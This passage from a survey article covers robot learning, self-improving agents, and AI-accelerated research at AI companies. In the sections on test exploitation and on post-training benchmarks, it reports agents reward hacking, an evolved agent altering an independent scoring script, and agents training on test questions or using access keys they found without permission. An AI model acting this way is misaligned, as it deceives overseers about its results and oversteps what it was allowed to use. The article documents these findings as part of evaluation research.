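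The figure covers this one job, in a proof of concept. Google DeepMind has not disclosed the number of trials, their length or the speed of the line. The number of trials affects how precise the figure is. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. Even at a true rate of 96%, a robot on a line that needs a part every 37 seconds would fail once in 25 parts, or about every 15 minutes.

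In the laboratory, Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rates rose by 30% to 100% relative to earlier models, depending on the kind of task. Success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. The skills of these models can be oddly narrow. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the preceding version unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in, which requires lining up the thread, only 36% of the time.

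### Levels of self-improvement

None of these results shows a robot getting better at improving itself. Zhou and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary practice with a six-level scale. A robot's level depends on what it changes without human help and on whether the benefit extends beyond the task it practiced.

| Level | What the robot changes and keeps | Where it does better |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, or only what people help it change | – |
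| L1 | How it does a task | The same task |
| L2 | Also how it improves | The same task |
| L3 | How it does a task | Other tasks |
| L4 | Also how it improves | Other tasks |
| L5 | As in L4, and each new way of improving produces a better robot than the last one did, from the same start and on the same budget | Other tasks |

Zhou and colleagues define a task by the sequence of skills it requires. Picking up a cup from a table is the same task as picking one up from the top of a cabinet, because both require only grasping. If the cup is inside a closed cabinet, the robot must open the door first, so this is a different task.

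Many impressive results look modest under this definition. HIL-SERL's policy for plugging in a USB connector handled different starting positions, but it always had to grasp the connector and then insert it. The system also relies on human corrections, which puts it at L0. In ENPIRE, the robot's results guide changes to the code that trains it, so the robot's experience affects how it learns. But the pin-insertion experiment tested the robot on the task it had practiced.

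ASPIRE provides better evidence of transfer. Its coding agent writes programs for a simulated robot, finds the step that failed, repairs the program and saves the lesson in a library. After building the library on short tasks, the agent used it without further practice on longer tasks that combined the same skills in new ways. This gain across tasks came from better saved guidance rather than from a better procedure for producing it.

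No system in the survey has been shown to reach L5, mostly because few researchers have let a robot revise how it improves, and fewer have compared the revised method with the old one under equal conditions. The comparison is also slow on real robots. If XDOF needs a day and a half to test one change to a skill, testing a new way of finding such changes would take many times longer.

### Learning ability, data or hardware

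The robots' bodies are probably not the main problem for most of these tasks. When a robot learns from demonstrations, a person has already done the task with that robot's arms and cameras. Better sensors would help, but more training data can sometimes replace them. The challenge designer interviewed by Scientific American had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, after training on more demonstrations.

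Computing speed is a more serious hardware limit. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra needed 18.56 seconds for one decision. At that speed, it could make about two decisions in the 37 seconds that a BMW line allows for loading each part. Putting a pen in a holder took it four hours and cost $55. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, predicts that this kind of delay can be overcome. Until then, a slow general model can work alongside a fast specialist. In one test, Astra only checked the movements that a VLA proposed, and the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% without new training data. In another, described in Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026), Astra and the VLA π0.5 together succeeded 48% of the time on part of a manipulation benchmark.

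The case for data as the bottleneck rests on where each kind of model fails. In the October simulation tests reported in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, general language models beat a specialist robot model at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to it at jobs a specialist has practiced, such as opening doors and pouring. Practice on the specific job also seems to have mattered at Mercedes-Benz. Jeff Cardenas, head of Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2, says that a few weeks of extra training brought marked gains and that performance fell only slightly on the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

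But not every gap in physical skill takes thousands of demonstrations to close, because some of the missing knowledge can be stated in a sentence. One language model in the October tests recognized a cooking pot but picked it up awkwardly. When given a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. A better learner might have worked that out from a clumsy first attempt.

Memory also makes a difference. With a record of its earlier actions, Astra put a block in a box in all four layouts of one test. Without the record, it succeeded in only two; in the others, it picked up the block but kept repeating a placement that had already failed. When an OpenAI employee had Astra draw the Golden Gate Bridge four times with a cheap robot arm, Astra reviewed each drawing and adjusted the pen's pressure and position. The wobbly lines of the first attempt became recognizable towers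 and cables.

Overall, the evidence favors the general-learner view on deciding what to do and the critics' view on delicate contact, where physical experience still seems to matter more than anything a model has read. The T-shirt result is a reason not to treat that boundary as fixed. Outsiders don't know how much robot data or simulation went into Astra's training, so its success with little practice in these tests may be partly due to earlier practice. A more direct test would count the physical attempts that successive models need to reach the same success rate on a job none of them has practiced. If that number kept falling for puzzle pieces and laundry as it has for blocks and pianos, better learning would be making up for missing physical experience.

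## Agents that rewrite their own improvement procedure

No robot surveyed in October 2026 had been shown to develop a method of improving that worked better than the one it replaced. Comparing the old and new methods is far easier with software agents, and a handful of experiments, mostly from 2026, did so. The later method usually produced better systems than the earlier one from the same starting point. But nearly all these experiments tested a single step, and an intelligence explosion would need many in a row.

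### From better answers to better improvers

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey from November, describes a round of improvement with a formula. Slightly simplified, it is

new X = I(X, Φ)

X is what the system changes, Φ is the feedback, and I is the improver, the part of the system that proposes and makes the changes. X can be an answer, an agent or the improver itself.

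Suppose a coding agent has put a bug fix in the wrong file. It can improve its answer by moving the fix to the right file, but this won't help with the next bug. Adding a tool that searches the whole project would improve the agent itself and help with later bugs too. The agent can also change the procedure it uses to improve itself. For example, if it used to redesign its tools after looking at one failure, it could start comparing twenty failures first. This change doesn't fix any bugs directly, but it should help the agent choose better tools later.

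Of planning, acting on the environment and improving its own learning, only the last can make a system's self-improvement recursive, because recursion requires gains that make the system better at producing further gains. Researchers often use the term more loosely. *AREX* (2026) applies it to a research agent that checks how confident it is in a provisional answer. If its confidence is too low, the agent either keeps its useful findings and looks for what is missing, or starts again from the original question. This loop improves the answer without changing the agent.

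### From proof to testing

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, has the strictest rule for changing itself. It runs a program that interacts with its environment and, alongside it, a search for proofs. Its designers give it axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its goal and what they know about its environment. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search, but only after proving that making the change now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search for a better one. If the axioms are true, every change it makes meets this condition.

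*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls self-improving systems that must prove a change helps before making it impractical in real-world settings. Suppose a coding agent is considering a rule to run all the tests before it submits a fix. To prove that the rule helps, it would need axioms about the bugs people will send it and about the behavior of a language model with billions of weights. Nobody knows how to write those axioms. The agent would also have to reject every good change whose benefit it couldn't prove, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that there will always be true statements it can't prove.

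Trying the rule on 60 bugs is much easier, so later systems use tests. But a test gives weaker evidence, because it covers only those bugs, luck affects the result, and a change that raises the current score may make the next improvement harder to find.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces proofs with tests and a kind of natural selection. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a harness around a language model whose weights never change. It then repeats these steps:

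1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents. At first the archive holds only the starting agent.
2. Show a language model the parent's code and its record on a coding task, and ask for one change that would make the agent better at coding in general.
3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on coding tasks. If it still works, add it to the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

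The archive keeps weak agents for the same reason that ALMA kept weak memory designs. Hyperagents, which builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses a similar rule for choosing parents. Each agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores, and n is the number of working children the agent already has. Suppose the three best agents score 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, so m is 0.45. If the top agent has four children, its weight is 0.62 × 1/5, or about 0.12. If the third has none, its weight is 0.38. The system is three times as likely to pick the weaker agent, because it hasn't yet tried building on it.

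After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. These scores may be slightly too high because they include some of the tasks that guided the search.

Here, an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, at least in part, because the parent changes its own code in the third step, which is a coding task like those in the tests. But people wrote the prompt for the second step, and the agent can't edit it. Outside programming, the overlap between the agent's tasks and self-improvement mostly disappears. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at modifying its own code.

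Even among coding agents, the one that performs best doesn't always produce the best descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system from a group that includes Schmidhuber, therefore evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform.

### What a hyperagent can change

A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another, the improver, that can edit the whole program, including itself. Both parts start out very simple. The task part calls a language model once and returns the reply. The improver receives the locations of the code and earlier results, the number of rounds left, and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

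The system can rewrite prompts, tools, memory, error handling, and the number and order of calls to the language model. It can't change the model's weights, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed to improve safety, make runs comparable and stop the system from raising its score by changing the test. They ran the generated code in closed containers without general internet access.

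The experiments covered four kinds of task. On Polyglot, a programming benchmark, the system's score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. This gain is similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, although the system's improvement procedure, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's, was not designed for programming.

The next two tasks are further from programming, and the system worked on both in the same runs of 100 rounds. In one, it reads a paper submitted to a machine learning conference and predicts whether the reviewers accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward formula for a simulated four-legged robot, and a standard algorithm then trains the robot with that formula. The goal during the runs was to make the robot walk forward, but in the final test it was to raise the robot's body as high as possible. With the obvious formula, which rewards height directly, the robot learns to stand tall, whereas with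 a better one it learns to jump.

On paper review, the typical score rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for a reviewing agent from an earlier project. The starting agent scored 0% only because it didn't give its answers in the required format. One later version that accepted 99% of the papers was right 49% of the time, so the real improvement is from about 50% to 71%. On the robot task, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The obvious formula scored 0.348, and the evolved agents nearly always found formulas that made the robot jump.

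Zhang and colleagues then removed one feature at a time. When they kept the original improver throughout, the typical run stayed at 0% on paper review and reached 0.213 on the robot task. When they removed the archive, so that each new agent replaced the last, the scores were 0% and 0.116. They also adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to the two tasks by hand, and it scored 59% and 0.348. The hyperagents scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. So without human help, the system roughly matched what people achieved by redesigning the improvement procedure themselves.

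The improvers had mostly learned to keep records. They wrote code to track scores across generations and store conclusions for later rounds, although the starting improver had no such memory and nobody had told the system to build one. According to one set of notes, generation 55 had judged 63% of papers correctly but was too harsh, generation 64 was better balanced, and generation 66 was far too lenient, accepting 94% of papers and getting only 52% right. The notes attributed this leniency to an overcorrection in the previous generation and proposed explicit grounds for rejection.

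### Moving an improver to a new subject

Zhang and colleagues kept the fourth task, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, for a separate test. The agent gives each solution 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and its score is how often it agrees with human experts. The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, choosing those whose descendants had improved the most in few steps. Each had 50 rounds to produce a good grader, during which its improver could not change.

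An evolved hyperagent brings two things to the new subject, its improver and its code for doing tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested these separately and together. The numbers are gains in accuracy:

| What they moved to mathematics | Gains in the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| The task code only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| The improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
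| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Every run with an evolved improver beat every run with the original improver, except one lucky run with the evolved task code. Transferring improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine along with their task code produced no gain. An improver learned something from tasks involving papers and robots that also helped with mathematics, as the general-learner view predicts.

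A large part of the 0.62 gain may come from finding and fixing a format problem. The starting agent again scored zero because it gave answers in the wrong format, and the language model could presumably grade many solutions correctly once the program could read its answers. A well-designed grader written by people scored 0.67 on the same test problems. However, the original improver usually failed to find and fix even the format problem in 50 rounds.

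The advantage also shrank with time. In a longer experiment of 200 rounds, all improvers could keep changing. The hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience on other subjects gave the system a head start, with no clear sign that it raised the final level. In all these settings, improvement leveled off within a few hundred rounds. The critics expected this, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of tasks may be responsible, much as Clune argued that a learner needs a continuing supply of new problems. (Clune is an author of both papers.)

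The system could also improve slightly on good human work. Starting from the human-designed grader, it raised accuracy on the full set of problems from 56.1% to 60.1%, mainly by recognizing more solutions that were almost or partly right.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the system rewrite its rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run it produced a variant of UCB, a method for slot-machine problems that balances picking options with good results against trying options it has rarely picked. Averaged over the paper-review and robot tasks, random choice scored 0.428, the system's own rules 0.491 and the human-designed rule 0.532. With five runs each, the differences were not significant, but nothing suggests that the system's rules were better than the human-designed one.

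### Two systems with a slower outer loop

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (July 2026) runs the two kinds of improvement at different speeds. A fast loop rewrites the agent's skills, which are written procedures for doing tasks. A slower loop rewrites the instructions for the five agents that improve those skills: an analyzer, a retriever, an allocator, a proposer and an evolver. The same five agents run the slower loop, so they rewrite their own instructions. The language model behind all of them stays frozen.

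Accuracy on new problems rose by 23.54 percentage points on OfficeQA, 16.09 on SealQA and 1.92 on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. These figures compare the full system with the bare model, so they include any gain that ordinary skills would have produced. The system also beat a version that improved only its skills, which is better evidence that the slower loop helped.

Weco AI's AIDE² improves an agent that does AI research. In the inner loop, the agent edits code to get a better result on a measurable research problem. The outer loop rewrites the agent to do this more efficiently, tests the new version on a varied set of problems, and keeps it if it does better. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reports that the outer loop went through seven versions of the agent in eight days without human help. The resulting agent beat one that Weco's engineers had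 tuned for two years. The company's paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), published in September, describes the human-built agent as one of the strongest on a benchmark of machine learning research.

AIDE² is a natural place to look for recursion because improving a research agent is itself AI research. If the evolved agent is better at research, it should also be better at running the outer loop. Weco checked this with a swap test.

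### The swap test

A rising score can't show that an improver is getting better, because the system it works on changes at the same time. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver would add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one will look eight times as good, although the two are equally good. Conversely, a better improver may bring smaller gains if it works on a system close to the top score, which has little room to improve.

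A swap test avoids both mistakes by giving the earlier and the later improver the same starting system and the same budget. If g(s, I) is the average gain when improver I works on system s, the later improver is better at that point if

g(s, later) > g(s, earlier)

The starting systems must be identical. Equal scores are not enough, since A and B had those too. The gain should be measured on tasks that neither improver used to choose its changes.

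Many researchers instead run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one, as MetaSkill-Evolve does. This comparison shows whether letting the improver change improves results over a run, but after the first few rounds the two improvers are working on different systems.

In Weco's swap test, the evolved agent and the human-built one each ran the outer loop three times from the same start. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and Weco called the result inconclusive. Three runs each might be too few to detect a small advantage. Still, the evolved agent was clearly better at research problems but showed no sign of being better at improving research agents, even though the two jobs are very similar.

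The experiment that moved only the improver to mathematics is also a swap test, and its result is much clearer. Its weakness is that, although Zhang and colleagues gave both improvers 50 rounds, an evolved improver may make more calls to the language model in each round, up to a time limit.

### What the October audit found

Chen and colleagues searched for papers that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, up to October 17, 2026. They found 173, of which 106 had appeared since the start of September. In 90 of them, researchers ran an improvement loop, reported the results and described the loop as recursive self-improvement.

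Of these 90 papers, 26 claimed that the improver itself had become better. Nearly all of the 26 supported the claim with some comparison, and it nearly always favored the new method. But the comparisons differed a great deal:

| Comparison | Papers |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver, identical start, equal budget | 4 |
| Earlier and later improver, identical start, budget not clearly equal | 3 |
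| Changing improver against frozen improver over a whole run | 7 |
| Some other comparison, such as with a different method | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The four proper swap tests mostly favored the later improver:

- STOP, from 2024, gave both improvers the same programming tasks and the same first attempts. The later improver did better when the language model behind it was GPT-4, but not when it was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.
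- MetaRSI made two copies of one released system. The original improver added 4.9 points to its copy, and the updated improver added 7.2 points to the other.
- Sivia, a system that learns to draw, gave its original and its learned improver the same skill and the same findings to work from. The learned one did better.
- MASS had an earlier and a later version of a model design workflows for the same tasks, and the later version's were better.

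MetaRSI is the strongest of these, because Chen and colleagues found that it used equal budgets and kept its test data sealed. Its updated improver gained almost 50% more than the original. MASS is harder to interpret because a single model acts as agent, evaluator and optimizer. Its overall gains were in scores from AI judges, while its results fell slightly on two benchmarks that check answers by running code, from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1.

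STOP's mixed result suggests that a model must already be fairly capable before it can improve its own improver. If so, that would help explain why EURISKO stalled. STOP tested only three language models, which is too few to show where such a threshold lies, and all three are old.

None of the four papers shows that the advantage keeps growing. That would take a series of swap tests in which each new improver beats the last, preferably by more each time. Two other papers in the audit come closer. RSIFlow applied the improvers from rounds 0 to 4 to the same starting agent, and an earlier study by Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada applied those from three successive rounds to the same starting model. The later improvers did better in both, but it is unclear whether either study gave the improvers equal budgets.

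The audit didn't count Hyperagents as a swap test because the transfer experiment it examined moved the task code along with the improver. The paper's November 3 version includes results from transferring the improver alone, which answer that objection.

Chen and colleagues also found that only 20 of the 90 papers reran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results properly, and that 54 tested the final system on tasks that weren't used to choose it. These two counts are less certain than the ones about improvers. An AI assistant read most of the papers first, and when a human independently reread a sample of 30, the two disagreed 177 times. A third reader sided with the human in 174 of those cases. Good tests of the final system were rarer in the corrected sample than in the assistant's reading of the other papers. For the comparisons between improvers, Chen and colleagues used the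 judgments of a separate coder who hadn't seen the first results.

### How loops come to exploit their own tests

A loop that keeps whatever scores best will also keep lucky results. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 test tasks, so its score typically varies by about 5 points between runs. If the loop tries 99 changes that make no difference and accepts every new record, it will accept about four of them and report a gain of between 12 and 13 points, according to Chen and colleagues' formulas. Testing the final agent on new tasks would show no gain on average.

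Real gains shrink on new tasks too. The Mendel Gödel Machine, another descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine, improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks it evolved on. It gained 10.0 and 13.3 percentage points on two collections of bugs it had not evolved on.

Flaws in the scoring are a bigger problem than luck, because a loop can learn to exploit them repeatedly. In a 2026 experiment by Chenyu Zhou, an AI judge marked a model's answers during training. The model learned to write more convincing answers, and the share that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, so adding a second AI judge would not have been a reliable check.

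The same thing happened to AIDE². Its inner agent could see the score it was trying to raise, and it often raised the score without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Weco therefore judged each version of the agent by a second score that the agent couldn't see, so a trick that worked only on the visible score didn't help a version survive. According to The Innermost Loop, the rate of reward hacking fell from 63% to 34%, although nobody had told the agent to cheat less.

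The remedy only partly worked. A rate of 34% is still high, and hiding the score doesn't help if an agent can access the program that calculates it. Chen and colleagues note that one of the evolved agents in Weco's September paper altered a scoring script meant as an independent check. EURISKO's self-crediting rule was an early example of the same behavior.

Other researchers have changed the rule for accepting improvements. REUSE, a method that Sun and colleagues published in 2026, requires stronger evidence when a loop has used the same test many times. In their experiments, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under other rules should have been rejected, compared with none under REUSE. The method reduces the risk of accepting a change that passed by luck, but it can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

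The safest arrangement is to keep the scoring out of the system's reach, as Zhang and colleagues did. But then the system can't improve the scoring, and in subjects without exact answers, better scoring may be what it needs most. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, from June 2026, lets its graders evolve along with its agents and checks each new grader against fixed human or factual judgments. Its proof-writing agent appeared to beat a human-engineered one when the panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, Chen and colleagues found that the evolved agent scored 4.03 and the human-engineered one 4.08.

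## AI systems doing AI research

In most of these experiments, the agents rewrote prompts, tools and procedures, but the language model behind them stayed the same. AI companies replace the model every few months, and they now use each model to do much of the work of building the next. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that help from AI was the main reason.

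### A loop that runs through a company

A hyperagent edits its own code, whereas Claude helps Anthropic's engineers develop later models. Claude writes training code and runs experiments, and people decide what to do with the results. Some months later, the company trains a new model with new weights, without improving the old one.

Self-improvement can still be recursive in this case, because the new model then works on its own successor. The system that improves is the whole company, including its staff, computers and current model. Its self-improvement is recursive if each new model makes the company better at producing the next one. People can take part in this process as long as they don't hold it up, although I. J. Good imagined a machine that designs its successor alone.

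In an early case, Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, had found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. The operation ran 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. These figures imply that the operation had taken up only about 5% of the training time.

A model had sped up the training of its successors, but only slightly, cutting a 100-day run to 99 days. This was a one-time gain, and AlphaEvolve would have to find another improvement to shorten training further.

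### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code was released in February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that the company's developers still had to check Claude's code line by line because it too often didn't work.

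The eightfold increase in code does suggest that more than typing sped up. A commenter on an essay by Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if half of an engineer's time goes to work other than coding, and every piece of code needs its share of that work, even instant coding would only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase means that the other work also got faster, or that much of the new code needs less of it.

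Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

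The size of the speedup depends on how slow the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against treating it as a gain in real training. AlphaEvolve's 23% is closer to the gain available when experts have already tuned the code. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same task is still strong evidence that later models are better at this kind of work.

In another experiment, Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models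 of the size Anthropic sells.

### How much faster researchers work

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published the following month, guessed with low confidence that AI had sped up the staff's work by a factor of about 1.55.

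There are good reasons to distrust such surveys. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier one at Anthropic and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In a trial METR ran in the first half of 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer with AI tools than without them. That result is out of date, but it has been hard to replace. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. Those who refuse may be the ones AI helps most, so the remaining data probably understate the speedup.

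One way around this is to compare two models instead of AI with no AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

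This comparison is close to a swap test for a laboratory, since two generations of the model started from the same point with the same amount of human time. The newer model helped more with improving training code, as recursive improvement requires. But this was a pilot on a single task with an exact score, and the budget limited only human hours, so Fable 5 may have used more computing power.

### OpenAI's research intern

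In the fall of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, OpenAI says it has met that goal. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

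By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organization. This ratio is a poor measure of output, since an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. Success rates are more informative, and they generally rose from January to July. However, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

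On November 18, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". Besides lines of code and numbers of experiments, it tracks OpenAI ECI, an index apparently named after the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Such an index rates the models the research produces, so it is closer to what matters than a count of code or experiments, but it can't separate AI's contribution from everything else that makes models better.

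### What agents achieve by themselves

Figures from companies mix the work of people with the work of models. *PostTrainBench* (March 2026) is a benchmark that tests agents working alone. Each agent gets a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and ten hours on one graphics processor to make it good at a particular test. This is a small version of post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained.

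*TrainExplorer* (2026) has newer results, from November, for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. The first column is a weighted average over seven tests, and the others show three of them:

| Who did the post-training | Average | Tool use | Open-ended chat | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 93.5% | 13.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 47.0% | 37.2% | 32.6% |
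| The model's developers | 44.8% | 84.0% | 49.2% | 29.6% |

Sol closed about four fifths of the gap between the base model and the official version. It beat the official version at tool use, where a program can check the answers, but did badly at chat, where a judge has to compare them. This fits the narrower view that learning extends only to tasks with exact feedback. Opus 4.8's results fit that view less well, since it did much better than Sol at chat and beat the official version at health advice, which also requires a judge. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could target one test at a time while the developers had to make one model that was good at everything.

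Some agents in the March experiments cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training their own, or using without permission access keys they had found.

Developers can also train models for this kind of work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce many post-training tasks for a model to practice on, so that it can learn the skill itself instead of relying on a well-designed harness. Future scores will therefore be as hard to interpret as those on ARC-AGI-3, where practice on similar games may explain part of the success.

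Models do less well on the newest and broadest benchmark. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), published on December 2, presents 45 research tasks by about 60 AI researchers. An agent starts from a working solution and has up to 12 hours on a high-end processor to improve it. The score measures how much of the gap between the starting solution and a perfect result the agent closes. If the starting solution solves 11% of problems and the agent's solves 74%, the agent has gained 63 of the 89 percentage points available, so it scores 71%.

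GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average score, 29.7%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks in pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from text. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet". They blame the agents' habits as much as their skills, because the agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts.

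A score of 30% isn't as low as it sounds, because a perfect result may be impossible, nobody has published human scores for comparison, and twelve hours is very little time for pre-training experiments. But the same model did much better at some stages of building a model than at others, which is odd if a model needs only to be a good learner to do good research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

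Benchmarks of separate tasks can't show whether an AI company as a whole is making faster progress. METR tried to find out by assessing Anthropic from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing.

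The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR leaves open two possibilities. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

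METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers reported "signs of life" there.

Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment, especially on the 80% figure.

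In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Anthropic has another threshold, which is met when AI doubles the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that the company wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it.

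### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that Anthropic's progress did not speed up because the computing power for training grew faster. But a laboratory also uses computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this second use accounts for much of the change. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

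software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the amount of research labor, by people or AI, and C is the computing power for experiments. If AI doubles L and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. But faster researchers have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to double C too, which doubles the speed of progress. Measured in logarithms, labor accounts for 55% of that doubling and computing power for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% the same way would attribute 44% to AI labor. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

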